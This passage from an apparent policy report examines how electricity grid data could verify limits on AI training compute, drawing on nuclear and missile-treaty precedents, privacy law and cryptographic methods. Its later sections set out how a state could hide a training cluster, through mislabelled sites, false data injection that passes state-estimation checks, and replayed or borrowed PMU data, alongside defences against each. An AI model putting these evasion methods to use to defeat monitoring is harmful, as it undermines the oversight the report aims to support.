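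The test ban system can survive such gaps because a nuclear explosion shakes the ground in many countries at once, so if one host's stations stop sending data, its neighbours' stations still pick up the signal. But the power swing of a data centre fades within a few substations, as Dominion's engineers found in Virginia. The CTBTO's stations also exist for the treaty, at locations the treaty lists, whereas a PMU belongs to a utility, which may move it, change its settings or switch it off for its own legitimate reasons.

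### The IAEA's cameras and seals

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, owns equipment much like the meter in the fourth design. It installs cameras, electronic seals and radiation detectors in nuclear plants, and many of these devices send their records to the agency with no inspector present. The cameras digitally sign their pictures inside sealed housings. One type of electronic seal sends light around a loop of optical fibre and logs the time whenever somebody opens the loop. Under the Additional Protocol, which most states have brought into force, a government must permit and protect these transmissions.

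Accounts of nuclear material reach the IAEA by a route closer to the one grid data would take. Plant operators keep the records, a national authority compiles them and the IAEA receives the reports. Under its standard agreement, the IAEA accepts this arrangement but must also make independent measurements. The agency also uses some of the plant operators' instruments, and has to make sure their readings are genuine, for instance by testing them with its own reference source. A verifier could check a utility's PMU in the same way, by sending an inspector at short notice to connect a portable reference meter to the same circuits and compare an hour of readings. That would cost far less than a permanent meter at every site, but it would only show that the PMU was accurate during the visit.

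A verifier can own monitoring equipment and still be denied its recordings. In February 2021 Iran reduced its cooperation with the IAEA and withheld recordings from some of the agency's cameras, to be released only if the United States lifted sanctions. In June 2022 it removed 27 cameras, and the agency lost its continuous record of activities such as making centrifuge parts. A treaty should therefore require the verifier's meter to transmit its readings as it takes them. If the host cuts the link, the verifier will still have every reading up to that moment.

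The IAEA has two further advantages. Its inspectors enter the plants, and they track material they can count, weigh and seal in a container. A meter at the grid connection measures only electricity, which verifiers cannot seal and check again a year later.

### Missile telemetry

The precedent for rivals giving each other some of their most sensitive technical data is the exchange of telemetry, the measurements that a missile transmits during a test flight. START I, signed by the United States and the Soviet Union in 1991, required each side to broadcast all the measurements its missiles made. The treaty, reproduced in NTI's *START I Treaty*, banned encryption, jamming, narrow beams, and capsules that would carry the data down out of the other side's reach. The testing side also had to hand over tapes of the broadcast within 65 days and provide data to help interpret them. Each side could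 still encrypt or encapsulate the data on up to eleven tests a year, and a test with both counted twice.

The side testing a missile chose what to measure, but it couldn't leave out much without hurting its own programme, because its engineers needed the data to develop the missile. The same principle could apply to grid data if the verifier received a copy of the stream that the operator uses to run the grid. To deceive the verifier, the state would then have to mislead its own control room or maintain two consistent sets of readings.

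The annex in the US Department of State's *Releasability of Telemetric Information* barred the side receiving telemetry from publishing it without agreement, and an AI agreement would surely need a similar rule.

When the United States and Russia were negotiating New START, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, wrote that telemetry was delaying the treaty because Russia no longer wanted to be obliged to share it. Russia was testing new missiles at the time and the United States was not, so Russia would have revealed more by sharing telemetry from its tests. The same argument would arise over grid data if one country had most of the world's large data centres.

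The compromise preserved the exchange of telemetry but limited it to a few launches. The treaty set a maximum of five launches a year on each side, according to NTI's *New START Treaty*. Each side was barred from encrypting telemetry only on launches whose data it was prepared to share. On any other launch, the annex published by the US Department of Defense let it hide the telemetry however it liked. The annex also excluded all data from the re-entry vehicles that carry the warheads. Each year from 2012 to 2019, the two sides agreed to share data from one launch each, in the Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Decision on the Number of Launches of ICBMs and SLBMs*.

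Much of the annex is about making the data readable, and drafters of a grid agreement could copy it almost line by line. Each recording had to come with a description of its format, the place of each measurement in it and, where possible, an explanation of any period with missing or poor data. The two sides also arranged to sell each other the machines that played the recordings. For PMU data, the equivalent would be a list of channels with their scaling factors. If a verifier applied the wrong current ratio, a 100 MW site could look like a 50 MW one.

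The exchange ended along with the rest of the treaty's verification. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 and stopped sending data, notifications and telemetry, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The United States then withheld its own telemetry. The US Department of State's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) explained that the two sides had to agree on the number of launches each year and that Russia refused to meet. Either side could therefore end the exchange by refusing to meet. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. In late September the Kremlin said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp (2026) in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should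 Have Started ‘Yesterday’*.

An AI agreement could remove the yearly hurdle by making the exchange continue unless both sides agree to stop it, but no wording would keep data flowing from a state that had decided to leave. Under START I, missile-test data was broadcast openly, so each side could record the other's broadcasts with its own receivers and compare the recordings with the tapes that arrived later. Even after 2023, both could watch each other's missile tests from outside. A verifier that lost its grid data would have no broadcast to record and would have only its archive and whatever satellites and spies could find.

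## Privacy and trade secrets

Households and companies both have reasons to object if their government offers their meter records to a foreign verifier. Households worry that the data shows how they live, and companies worry that it shows what they are working on. The risk to each depends on how detailed the data is and which customers the verifier asks about.

### What a meter shows about a home

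A kettle draws two or three kilowatts for a few minutes, while a fridge draws far less but switches on and off all day. Since the 1990s, engineers have worked on picking out such patterns from a single meter, mostly to help people save energy. This technique is called non-intrusive load monitoring. *Evaluating Privacy Measures for Load Hiding* (2024) lists what researchers think load data can reveal, including mealtimes, sleeping hours, when a home is empty and which television channel is on.

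The results depend heavily on the appliance. *Lightweight Low-Frequency Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring via Karhunen-Loève Feature Distillation* (Peeris, Thennakoon et al., 2026) compared five methods on readings taken every 10 seconds in homes not used in training. Each method's F1 score combines the share of real uses it catches with the share of its detections that are correct. In the British test home, the best methods scored 95% for the fridge and 96% for the kettle, but only 28% for the washing machine. These scores overstate performance in a real home, because the input was the sum of just five appliances and a real home has dozens.

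The analysis also takes little computation. The method that Peeris and colleagues propose takes 2.78 milliseconds per 1,000 readings on one processor thread. A home metered every 10 seconds produces about 3.15 million readings a year, so checking a year of its data for one appliance takes about nine seconds. Checking a million homes would take 100 threads about a day.

Utilities normally collect much coarser data. Irish meters record every 30 minutes, which Nanjundamurthy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Questionnaire-Guided Disaggregation of Energy Appliance Use for Domestic Smart Meter Data*, found too coarse to identify most appliances. When they used meter data alone to split one household's use into nine categories, the results differed from the energy supplier's own estimates by an average of 18 percentage points per category. Estimates from a short questionnaire about the home, without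 meter data, differed by only 3.3 points.

Big loads are still visible in half-hourly data. The same researchers detected electric car charging at 283 of 2,968 Irish meters, although they could not confirm that those homes had cars. An AI server in a home would be easier to spot than a car, since the server would run all day.

Coarse data can also reveal a good deal about who lives in a home. Radovanovic, Schirl and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Socio-Demographic Characteristics from Load Profiles with Varying Time Granularities*, studied more than 1,000 households over a year and found that hourly readings predicted residents' characteristics nearly as well as 15-minute ones. *Quantifying the Utility-Privacy Tradeoff in the Smart Grid* (2014) presents a model in which the privacy of a household's income improves quickly as readings become less frequent. But the model makes the unrealistic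 assumption that electricity use in one period is independent of use in the next, so the result from real households deserves more weight. Switching from 15-minute to hourly data would therefore do little to protect privacy.

### How courts and regulators have treated access

The leading American ruling is the Seventh Circuit's *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018). The city of Naperville, Illinois, owns its electricity utility, which recorded residents' use every 15 minutes and kept the data for up to three years. Residents could not opt out. The federal appeals court held that this was a search under the US Constitution's Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches. It reasoned that the readings reveal things about a home that officials could otherwise learn only by going inside. The court rejected the city's argument that residents gave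 up their privacy by choosing to buy its electricity, because people who need power at home have no real choice.

The court still allowed the collection because it found the search reasonable. Utility staff, not the police, collected the data, and the city had promised not to give it to the police without a warrant or court order. The court also thought modernising the grid was a substantial public interest. But it warned that it might decide differently if a city took readings more often, or if police or other officials outside the utility could get them more easily.

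This reasoning fits an AI agreement poorly, because a verifier would be an outsider seeking the data to enforce a rule. The court's example of an intrusive inference was that very high readings at odd hours could suggest a home was using lamps to grow cannabis. Verifiers searching for hidden computing would look for similar readings.

The ruling has limits. The case never reached trial, so the court accepted the residents' claims about the data without testing them. Kerr (2018) notes in *Public Utility's Recording of Home Energy Consumption Every 15 Minutes* that the holding applies at least until smart meters come into general public use. Most American homes now have one. Older kinds of records get less protection. In 2011 the Eighth Circuit, another federal appeals court, allowed police to obtain a suspect's ordinary utility records without a warrant.

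In Sacramento, California, a utility searched its customers' records for the police, and residents sued. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group whose lawyers represented the residents, the Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD) spent more than a decade helping police look for cannabis growers. Several times a year, the police asked SMUD to search the records of all 650,000 customers for high electricity use and suspicious patterns in hourly data. SMUD passed on more than 33,000 tips.

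Some of those tips pointed at innocent people. Alfonso Nguyen, one of the residents who sued, gives his account in EFF's *Asian American Liberation Network v. SMUD et al*. Sheriff's deputies came to his home twice, and on the second visit they told him SMUD had reported his electricity use as too high. They accused him of growing cannabis, and one put a hand on his gun. Nguyen says nobody has ever grown cannabis there. EFF also says that more than 85% of the city's cannabis fines fell on owners of Asian descent, and that a police official removed non-Asian names from one of SMUD's lists. Choosing which flags to follow up can therefore do as much harm as the test that produces them.

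The residents won on narrow grounds in January 2026. The Sacramento County Superior Court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026) found that SMUD had violated a California law on the confidentiality of customers' electricity data, and ordered the utility to stop giving police customer data for whole zip codes without an "ongoing investigation". The court rejected the residents' claim under the state constitution and all claims against the city and its police chief. According to EFF's *Motion for Attorney's Fees and Costs* (2026), the lawsuit ended the practice, and the lawyers asked for about $2.1 million in fees.

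SMUD searched its own database and gave the police a list of suspects, much like the treaty design in which records stay in the country and the verifier receives only answers. Keeping the raw readings at the utility therefore doesn't settle the legal question. The Sacramento ruling rests on a state statute, which a federal law implementing a treaty could override. But Congress would have to pass that law, and its members would surely hear about the Sacramento case.

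In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable living person, including a household's meter readings. An organisation that collects personal data for one purpose, such as billing, generally can't reuse it for an incompatible one, and it must limit the data to what the purpose requires. The GDPR also restricts transfers to other countries and to international organisations. In 2020 France's data protection authority, enforcing the GDPR, ordered the energy suppliers EDF and Engie to change how they obtained customers' consent to collect detailed smart meter readings.

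A European law could authorise the sharing, but it would have to be proportionate. In 2014 the EU's highest court struck down a directive that made telecoms companies store records of everyone's calls and messages, partly because it covered people with no link to any crime. A law that sent every household's readings abroad could be challenged on the same ground. Restricting the search to large connections would avoid most of the problem, because company data mostly falls outside the GDPR, although a sole trader's can fall within it.

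### What a power trace shows about a company

Unlike households, large computing sites have little privacy to lose, but their power data can reveal valuable trade secrets. At a 100 MW site with about 77,000 H100s, the load rises and begins to swing once a second when a training run starts. When the run ends, the load falls and the swing stops. If the two dates are 30 days apart, anyone with the power data can estimate that the company used about 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train one model. A rival would learn roughly how large the training run was, and that a release might be coming, before the company announced anything.

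A site's load shows how full it is. A site that can draw 100 MW but has averaged 55 MW for months may have lost a customer or may be waiting for chips. Either fact would interest investors and rival landlords. A permanent increase in peak load suggests that new hardware has arrived.

The rhythm reveals something about the work. Kimpson and colleagues note that the iteration rate can differ between runs depending on the size of the model and of each batch of data, how the developer divides the work among chips, and the hardware. A rival couldn't work out a model's size from a single frequency, because the other factors could also affect it. But a change in the rhythm would show that the developer had changed something, and a rival who already knew which chips the developer used could narrow down what.

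Electricity traders could also profit from the data. Suppose a 500 MW campus is about to finish a run and will draw 300 MW less tomorrow. If each 100 MW of demand adds a hypothetical $0.50 to the price of a megawatt-hour, the price will fall by $1.50. A trader who learns this before tomorrow's prices are set, and sells 1,000 MW in advance for the whole day, gains $36,000. The price would fall much further on a day when generation was scarce. EU law already bans insider trading in wholesale electricity, and the ban would have to cover the verifier's staff.

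These worries are reasonable, but the local utility already sees all of this data, and the recorders that grid operators want at data centres will give it more detail. The question is what harm would come from also sharing the data with another organisation, particularly one whose members include the home governments of rival companies.

Delaying the data's release removes most of the market problem, since last week's power trace is little help in predicting tomorrow's price. Texas's grid operator publishes individual power plants' offers after 60 days on the same principle. Delay helps less with trade secrets, because the size of a training run stays sensitive at least until the company releases the model. With a 60-day delay, the verifier also couldn't detect a run of less than 60 days until it had finished.

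### Leaving households out of the search

The verifier doesn't need household data, because it can search only customers whose peak demand is above 1 MW. That is about a hundred times a home's peak, so the search would include no homes.

Baker and colleagues similarly limit their whole verification scheme to uses of thousands of AI chips for several months, so that it doesn't intrude on smaller projects. But they also want verifiers to rule out large decentralised collections of chips, which could bring small customers back into the search.

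A developer that needs 10,000 H100s, which draw about 13 MW at 1.3 kW each, could split them among 100 business premises. Each site would hold 100 chips and draw 130 kW, as much as many ordinary shops and workshops. To detect these sites, the verifier would have to lower its threshold from 1 MW to about 100 kW. It would still receive no data on homes, but it would receive data on millions of small businesses, including some owned by individuals with privacy rights.

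The same chips could go into 1,250 homes, with one eight-chip server in each. Home internet connections are far too slow for ordinary synchronous training, so this would suit only unusual training methods or running finished models. A server would draw about 10.4 kW around the clock, or 91,000 kWh a year, nearly ten times what an average American home uses. A verifier could find it from yearly totals, without 15-minute readings. Yearly totals don't show when people sleep, but searching them this way would produce a list of homes with unusually high use, which is what the Sacramento police were asking for.

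The reply therefore holds as long as the treaty concerns large sites, but it is weaker under the strictest proposals. The draft treaty that starts monitoring at 16 H100s, about 20 kW, sets its threshold at only twice the peak demand of an ordinary home.

### Totals without individual readings

Several cryptographic and statistical methods could let a verifier use small customers' data without seeing it. With secure aggregation, each meter's report looks like random noise, but the reports add up to the correct total. Suppose homes A, B and C are using 2, 5 and 3 kW. Each pair of meters shares a secret random number: 700 for A and B, 250 for A and C, and 430 for B and C. In each pair, one meter adds the number to its report and the other subtracts it, so the random numbers cancel when the reports are summed.

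| Meter | Reading | Masks | Sum | Report (remainder after dividing by 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +700 +250 | 952 | 952 |
| B | 5 | −700 +430 | −265 | 735 |
| C | 3 | −250 −430 | −677 | 323 |
| Total | 10 | 0 | 10 | 2,010, which leaves 10 |

The masks cancel in the total. Taking remainders makes every report from 0 to 999 equally likely, whatever the home is using, so nobody can learn anything about meter B's usage from its report of 735 alone. The meters need fresh masks for each reading. If meter C loses its connection, its masks no longer cancel, and the other two reports give 687 when the true total is 7. Practical schemes need a way to correct this.

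Other schemes get the same result with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer add encrypted numbers without decrypting them. *Avoiding Occupancy Detection from Smart Meter using Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) describes one such scheme that also produces a bill the customer can check.

Totals would be enough for the method that Malaysia's utility uses against illegal cryptocurrency miners, which compares the power entering a neighbourhood with the sum of its customers' meter readings. They are much less useful for finding a cluster that pays for its electricity. If 5,000 homes should use about 5.5 MW and the total is 15.5 MW, there is a large extra load, but the total doesn't show which customer is responsible. One server in one home would add only about 0.2% to the expected 5.5 MW.

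Totals can also leak. If a verifier gets the total for 5,000 homes and then the total for 4,999 of them, the difference is one family's reading. Differential privacy protects against this by adding random noise. A release has differential privacy at level ε if, for any two sets of records D and D′ that differ in one household, and any set of results S,

Pr[release from D is in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[release from D′ is in S]

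At ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105. One household's presence can therefore change the chance of any result by at most about 10%, so the result says almost nothing about that household. The usual way to achieve this is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, whose scale is

b = Δ / ε

where Δ is the most that one household can change the total. For a home that draws up to 10 kW and ε = 0.1, the scale is 10 / 0.1 = 100 kW. The noise exceeds a size t with probability e^(−t/b), so it is bigger than 300 kW only about 5% of the time, and bigger than 1 MW about once in 22,000 releases. A 10 MW site that raises a neighbourhood from 5.5 to 15.5 MW still stands out clearly.

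Noise of this scale gives a 10 MW customer an ε of 100, which is no protection, so the site stands out. That suits a verifier looking for large sites, but it means that differential privacy does nothing for a data centre's trade secrets. The noise also hides an eight-chip server in a home nearly as well as it hides the family's electricity use, so it would fail in the one case where the verifier needed household data.

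Each additional release weakens the privacy protection. By the simplest accounting, the ε of each release adds up, so 96 quarter-hourly totals in a day at ε = 0.1 make 9.6, and e^9.6 is almost 15,000. To keep the whole day at 0.1, the utility would need to add noise of scale 9.6 MW to every reading, about as large as the load of a 10 MW site. More careful accounting reduces the noise, but for a full year of quarter-hourly readings it would still be tens of megawatts. Monthly averages work better because twelve of them with a combined ε of 0.1 need noise of scale 1.2 MW, usually well below the load of a 10 MW site.

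If the utility adds the noise, it sees the true readings first. *DREAM* (2012) avoids this by combining the two methods. Each meter adds a small part of the noise and then encrypts its reading, so the utility can recover only the noisy total. In tests with groups of 100 homes and readings every 10 minutes, the best of four attacks was off by about 2.5 hours on average in estimating when a household had switched on its television.

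A dishonest state could choose noise that hides a site and claim it was random. To prevent this, the treaty would need a way to fix the random numbers in advance, for instance by having each side contribute half of them.

### Answers without readings

Large declared sites need a method that protects the power trace itself. One option is to put the verifier's detector in a sealed box at the site's grid connection and let it send out only a yes or no each day. Kimpson and colleagues' detector would fit this role if its scores were combined over a day. The verifier would not see the continuous power trace and would learn nothing about how full the site was.

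If a site declares no training, the answer to "Is this site training?" should always be "no", which reveals nothing new about an honest company. At a site with permission to train, a daily answer would reveal when every run starts and ends. A better question for these sites, asked once a quarter, is whether they have stayed within their declared energy use.

The company must be confident that the box sends nothing else, even through the timing of its messages, and the verifier must be confident that nobody has altered it. Baker and colleagues address the same problem with sensors inside data centres by proposing that both sides vet the devices and that physically secured chips do the analysis.

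If the box reports only "yes" or "no", the verifier also can't re-examine the readings. When the box reports "yes" and the company says it was running a scientific simulation, the verifier can't tell from that answer whether the company is right. The box could store its readings in encrypted form and require keys from both the verifier and the company to unlock them. A guilty company would refuse to unlock them, but its refusal would be a reason for an inspection.

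Zero-knowledge proofs need no box with a built-in test. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For meter data it could start with a commitment, a number that fixes a reading without disclosing it. A common form is

C = gˣ · hʳ

where x is the reading, r is a secret random number, and g and h are public values in a mathematical group chosen so that nobody can work back from C to x. The meter signs each commitment when it takes the reading. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their readings, because the exponents add.

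Suppose a site has agreed to use no more than 60 MWh in any hour, and its four quarter-hour readings are 14, 15, 13 and 16 MWh. The proof then goes as follows:

1. The verifier checks the meter's signature on the four commitments and multiplies them. The result is a commitment to the total, 58, although the verifier can't see that number.
2. It divides g⁶⁰ by the result, which gives a commitment to the gap, 60 − 58 = 2.
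3. The operator writes the gap in binary, 000010, commits to each of the six digits, and proves that each one is either 0 or 1.
4. The verifier checks that the six digits, weighted 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, add up to the committed gap.

If the total had been 61 MWh, the gap would have been −1, which six binary digits cannot represent, so the operator could not have produced a proof. The verifier learns only that the site kept to its limit, not whether it used 58 MWh or 5.

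The same method could shorten the list of suspects in a search for flat loads by clearing customers with ordinary loads without revealing their readings. A customer's load factor is below 0.8 if its average demand is less than 0.8 times some reading during the year. The 10 MW office campus from the earlier example averages 4 MW. Its utility could prove that this average is less than 0.8 times one hidden reading (0.8 times 10 MW, or 8 MW) without disclosing either number. The smelter, with an average of 9.4 MW, could not pass this test, and its operator would have to explain the load in some other way.

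Existing meters don't sign commitments, so this would need new software or new meters. The verifier's questions would also have to be limited. If it could ask whether the total was below 60, then below 30, then below 45, it would need only about six answers to find the exact total.

| Method | What it hides | From whom | Cost to the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of large connections only | All household readings | The verifier | Misses computing spread over small connections |
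| Secure aggregation | Each customer's reading | The verifier, and the utility if the meters apply the masks | Can't tell which customer caused a high total |
| Differential privacy | Any one household's share of a total | Anyone who sees the released totals | Few releases, and small clusters disappear along with the homes |
| Yes-or-no detector | The site's power trace | The verifier, and rivals or traders who might get the data from it | Depends on a single test, with no readings to re-examine unless both sides unlock them |
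| Zero-knowledge proof | Everything except the proved statement | The verifier | New meters, and a limited number of questions |

The utility still sees a large site's readings under all of these methods, because it has to bill for the electricity. The methods therefore don't protect a company from its own government or from leaks at the utility.

The methods also depend on accurate meter readings. If a meter records only half of what a site draws, the masks will still cancel, and the operator may be able to give a valid proof that the site kept to a limit it broke.

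## Falsified data and what would expose it

A government that wants to hide a cluster can falsify the data before a verifier sees it. Research on grid security usually treats the forger as an outsider, such as a hacker, who has to break into the network and work out its layout. Under a treaty, the forger may be the inspected state, which already knows the layout, has years to prepare, and can give orders to the utility, the technicians who set the meters and the officials who compile the registry. Digital signatures help little against such a forger because it can feed the instruments false inputs.

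### False labels in the registry

Suppose the state wants to hide the 100 MW training cluster from the earlier examples. If it leaves the cluster out of the registry, the meter records will show a 100 MW customer with no entry. If it lists the cluster at 40 MW, they will contradict the entry. Either way, it also has to falsify electrical readings. Changing one reading forces it to change others, because the power entering a substation has to equal the power leaving it.

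Listing the site as an aluminium smelter with its true load is much easier, because it takes one false line in a file and no tampering with meters. The site's readings match the flows on the lines that feed it, the power stations did generate the electricity, and the bills add up. The state could also divide the load on paper among 20 fictitious businesses of 5 MW each, and the substation's total would still be correct.

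The verifier then has to check whether the site makes metal. Smelting a tonne of aluminium takes roughly 14 MWh, so a smelter drawing 100 MW all year makes about 63,000 tonnes. It needs nearly twice that weight of alumina, the refined ore. Moving the alumina in and the metal out would take about 20 loads a day in 25-tonne trucks. Inspectors could look for the trucks, or for a railway or port used instead. Foreign suppliers' export records would also help, because the state can't forge them as it can its own customs data.

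Satellite images are the obvious next check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes what an analyst can see at a resolution of 50 centimetres. Large data halls tend to have flat, pale roofs, clusters of big circular cooling fans, rows of evenly spaced backup generators along the walls and a substation next door. A building of the same size with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so checking the 55 sites on the earlier shortlist would cost very little.

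The same study gives a good reason not to rely on paperwork. It compared images of Khazna's data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and xAI's Colossus in Memphis with what the companies had announced, and found inconsistencies. The companies' announcements, permits and timelines were unreliable even though neither company was trying to deceive a treaty verifier.

Satellite evidence works best for sites of at least 50 to 100 MW. Smaller data centres may occupy existing buildings with none of these features. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors, and in hot countries the substation may be too. Satellite images also can't show which chips a data centre contains.

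The false label that is hardest to expose is therefore one close to the truth. If the state lists the cluster as an ordinary cloud data centre that does no training, the roof, fans, generators and substation are all consistent with that label. To detect the training, the verifier would need an inspector inside the building or its own fast power meter at the site.

### Why readings that agree can still be false

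If the state can't use a false label, perhaps because the verifier inspects every large site, it may try to falsify the readings themselves. The standard defence is state estimation, the calculation by which an operator infers the condition of the whole grid from many measurements and flags those that don't fit. It rests on a simple relation:

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m meter readings, and x is the list of n unknown quantities that describe the grid, usually the voltage angles at its substations. H is a table of numbers that follows from the layout of the grid and the electrical properties of its lines, and e is the list of meter errors. There are more readings than unknowns, so the operator can look for the x that fits them all best. If W is a table that gives accurate meters more weight, the best fit is

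x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

The residual, ‖z − Hx̂‖, is the size of the remaining mismatch. When it exceeds a threshold τ, the operator concludes that at least one reading is bad.

Suppose a grid has three substations, A, B and C, with a line joining each pair. A has a power station, B supplies a town and C supplies the data centre. Each line carries 100 MW for every degree by which the voltage at one end lags the voltage at the other. The two unknowns are x_B and x_C, the lags at B and C relative to A, and their true values are 0.8° and 0.9°. The data centre draws 100 MW, but the state wants to report 40 MW.

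| Reading (MW) | Formula (the numbers in H) | True | Site's meter altered alone | 60 MW removed everywhere | 60 MW moved to the town |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line A to B | 100x_B | 80 | 80 | 60 | 100 |
| Line A to C | 100x_C | 90 | 90 | 50 | 70 |
| Line B to C | 100x_C − 100x_B | 10 | 10 | −10 | −30 |
| Power station at A | 100x_B + 100x_C | 170 | 170 | 110 | 170 |
| Town at B | 200x_B − 100x_C | 70 | 70 | 70 | 130 |
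| Data centre at C | 200x_C − 100x_B | 100 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Residual | | 0 | 42.4 | 0 | 0 |

If each meter has a typical error of 1 MW and the operator accepts a false alarm 1% of the time, the threshold is about 3.6 MW. Altering only the data centre's meter gives a residual of 42.4 MW, which the test easily detects. The last two columns pass perfectly, although five of the six readings in each are false.

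Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that this holds for any grid described by such a linear model. If the forger adds a list of changes a to the readings, and a = Hc for some list c, the best fit shifts from x̂ to x̂ + c. The residual becomes

‖z + Hc − H(x̂ + c)‖ = ‖z − Hx̂‖

which is what it was before. In plain terms, the false readings are exactly what honest meters would report if the grid were in a different condition, and the test can only ask whether some condition of the grid would explain the readings. To remove the 60 MW, c is −0.2° at B and −0.4° at C. To move it to the town, c is +0.2° at B and −0.2° at C.

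The forger needs to alter only some of the country's meters. In the longer journal version of the work, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) simulated a standard test grid with 300 substations and 1,122 meters, and found that altering 10 meters was enough in most cases to set one chosen unknown to a chosen false value. An ordinary PC took about a tenth of a second to find a set of changes to only four meters, though those changes weren't designed to produce any particular false value.

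A hacker who wanted to falsify grid data would face serious obstacles. The layout of a grid changes often because of daily maintenance and unexpected faults, and usually only the control centre knows it. Many of the meters are in protected substations, and experienced operators might notice something odd. But a state that gives orders to the control centre has the current layout and access to the substations, and the operators work for it.

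Their proof also relies on a simplified "DC" model, which ignores voltage magnitudes and becomes inaccurate on large grids. The full "AC" equations would expose a careless forgery built on the simple model. But Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, found the same weakness in the full equations, because readings that obey the physics pass the residual test no matter how they were produced. They also built false readings from past data and the general form of the equations, and tried them on simulated grids of 14 to 200 substations. They did this without the details of the particular grid, which a state would have.

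A small falsification can go undetected without any mathematics. In the three-substation example, understating the data centre's load by 3 MW on its own meter adds a mismatch of only about 2 MW, which is below the threshold. Those 3 MW are enough to power about 2,300 H100s.

A state could also hide a cluster lower down the network, in the gap between what a utility supplies and what it bills. If an area takes 500 MW and normally loses 25 MW to heat and theft, the state could leave a 10 MW cluster out of the customer records and report losses of 35 MW, or 7% instead of 5%. A verifier comparing similar areas might question the higher figure, but a country where theft is common could plausibly blame theft.

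### What a trusted measurement adds

A trusted measurement makes forgery harder because the forger has to make the rest of the record fit a number it can't alter. Suppose the verifier puts its own meter on the line from A to C, where it reads the true 90 MW. The record with 60 MW removed now has a residual of about 36.5, and the record with 60 MW moved to the town has a residual of about 18.3, so both fail the test.

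The state can still find a forgery that passes. The trusted reading fixes x_C at 0.9°, but the state can choose x_B. If it raises x_B to 1.4°, it must report 140 MW on the line from A to B, 50 MW flowing from C to B, 230 MW from the power station, 190 MW in the town and 40 MW at the data centre. These readings agree with each other and with the trusted meter. But to hide 60 MW, the state must invent 120 MW of demand in the town and 60 MW of generation. A verifier can investigate why the town's reported electricity use is nearly three times last year's.

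The meter would be more useful on the data centre's own supply. The state then couldn't understate that site's power use, whatever other figures it falsified. It could still hide a 20 MW cluster in the town by reporting the town's load as 50 MW and adjusting the figures for the lines and the power station to match. A trusted meter at a declared site therefore provides strong evidence about that site but almost none about undeclared ones.

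Two trusted meters, on the lines from A to B and from A to C, would determine both unknowns, so the state could not falsify the other readings undetected. More generally, *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* proves that protecting a set of "basic" measurements, just enough to determine every unknown, is both necessary and sufficient to detect forgeries of the form a = Hc. Liu and colleagues show that, with m meters and n unknowns, someone who controls more than m − n meters can always find a forgery that passes. The example has six meters and two unknowns, so controlling five meters is enough, and a single trusted meter would not prevent forgery.

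The verifier would need about 300 trusted measurements on the 300-substation test grid, or about one per substation. National grids have many thousands of substations. No government would accept foreign meters at every one, and no verifier could maintain that many.

PMUs make the task somewhat easier because each one can cover several substations. *Preventing Outages under Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attack with Secured PMUs* (2022) notes that a secured PMU measuring both voltage and current guarantees the angles at its own substation and all neighbouring ones. In the example, a single secured PMU at C would guarantee every angle, since A and B are both neighbours, but on a real grid it would guarantee only the angles in one small neighbourhood.

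The verifier can also choose to protect only the parts of the grid that matter to it. *Strategic protection against data injection attacks on power grids* (2011) offers a fast method for choosing which readings to protect and where to put secure PMUs, and *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (2013) shows how to defend only selected substations. In one of its examples, protecting a PMU at one substation and a single meter on the line to a neighbouring substation is enough to defend the neighbour. A verifier with a few hundred declared sites could protect the area around each and accept that readings from the rest of the grid could still be forged.

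The grid's owner supplies the table H, a problem that engineers worried about hackers can mostly ignore. If the state leaves a power line off the map it gives the verifier, power can reach the data centre by a route that nobody is measuring, and the verifier can draw the wrong conclusion even if the trusted meters are accurate. A satellite can see pylons and an extra bay at the substation, but the Federation of American Scientists points out that the cables into a data hall may run underground. The verifier would have to walk the site and trace every supply before relying on the meters.

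### Replayed and borrowed PMU data

An easier forgery would be to send real data from the wrong time or place. The state could replace data from a week of training in October with data that the same PMU recorded during a quiet week in June. The power, voltage and current readings would be genuine and consistent with one another.

Researchers have worked on detecting falsified PMU data for about a decade. Their basic method is to compare PMUs that are electrically close. A voltage dip at one substation also appears at neighbouring ones, so a replayed stream stops matching those around it. *Fast Sequence Component Analysis for Attack Detection in Synchrophasor Networks* (2015) presents a classifier trained on real data from the Bonneville Power Administration, a US federal operator in the Pacific Northwest, and on nine sets of falsified data made by playing back recordings in different ways.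 The classifier caught most of the fakes with few false alarms. *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks in Transmission- and Distribution-level PMU Data* (2020) repeats the test on Bonneville's 500 kV network and on a lower-voltage network shared by several universities, and reports that the same features worked on both.

Real data borrowed from another site is harder to catch. The state could send live readings from a smelter under the data centre's name, and because they are live, they would follow the grid's general movements. *Multi-View Convolutional Neural Network for Data Spoofing Cyber-Attack Detection in Distribution Synchrophasors* (Qiu, Tang and colleagues, 2020) explains that frequency measurements across one synchronous area share the same main trend, but each place adds tiny variations that depend mostly on the layout of the local network. In the paper's example, these variations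 stayed within 5 thousandths of a hertz once the trend was filtered out. A classifier can learn them and detect data that comes from somewhere else.

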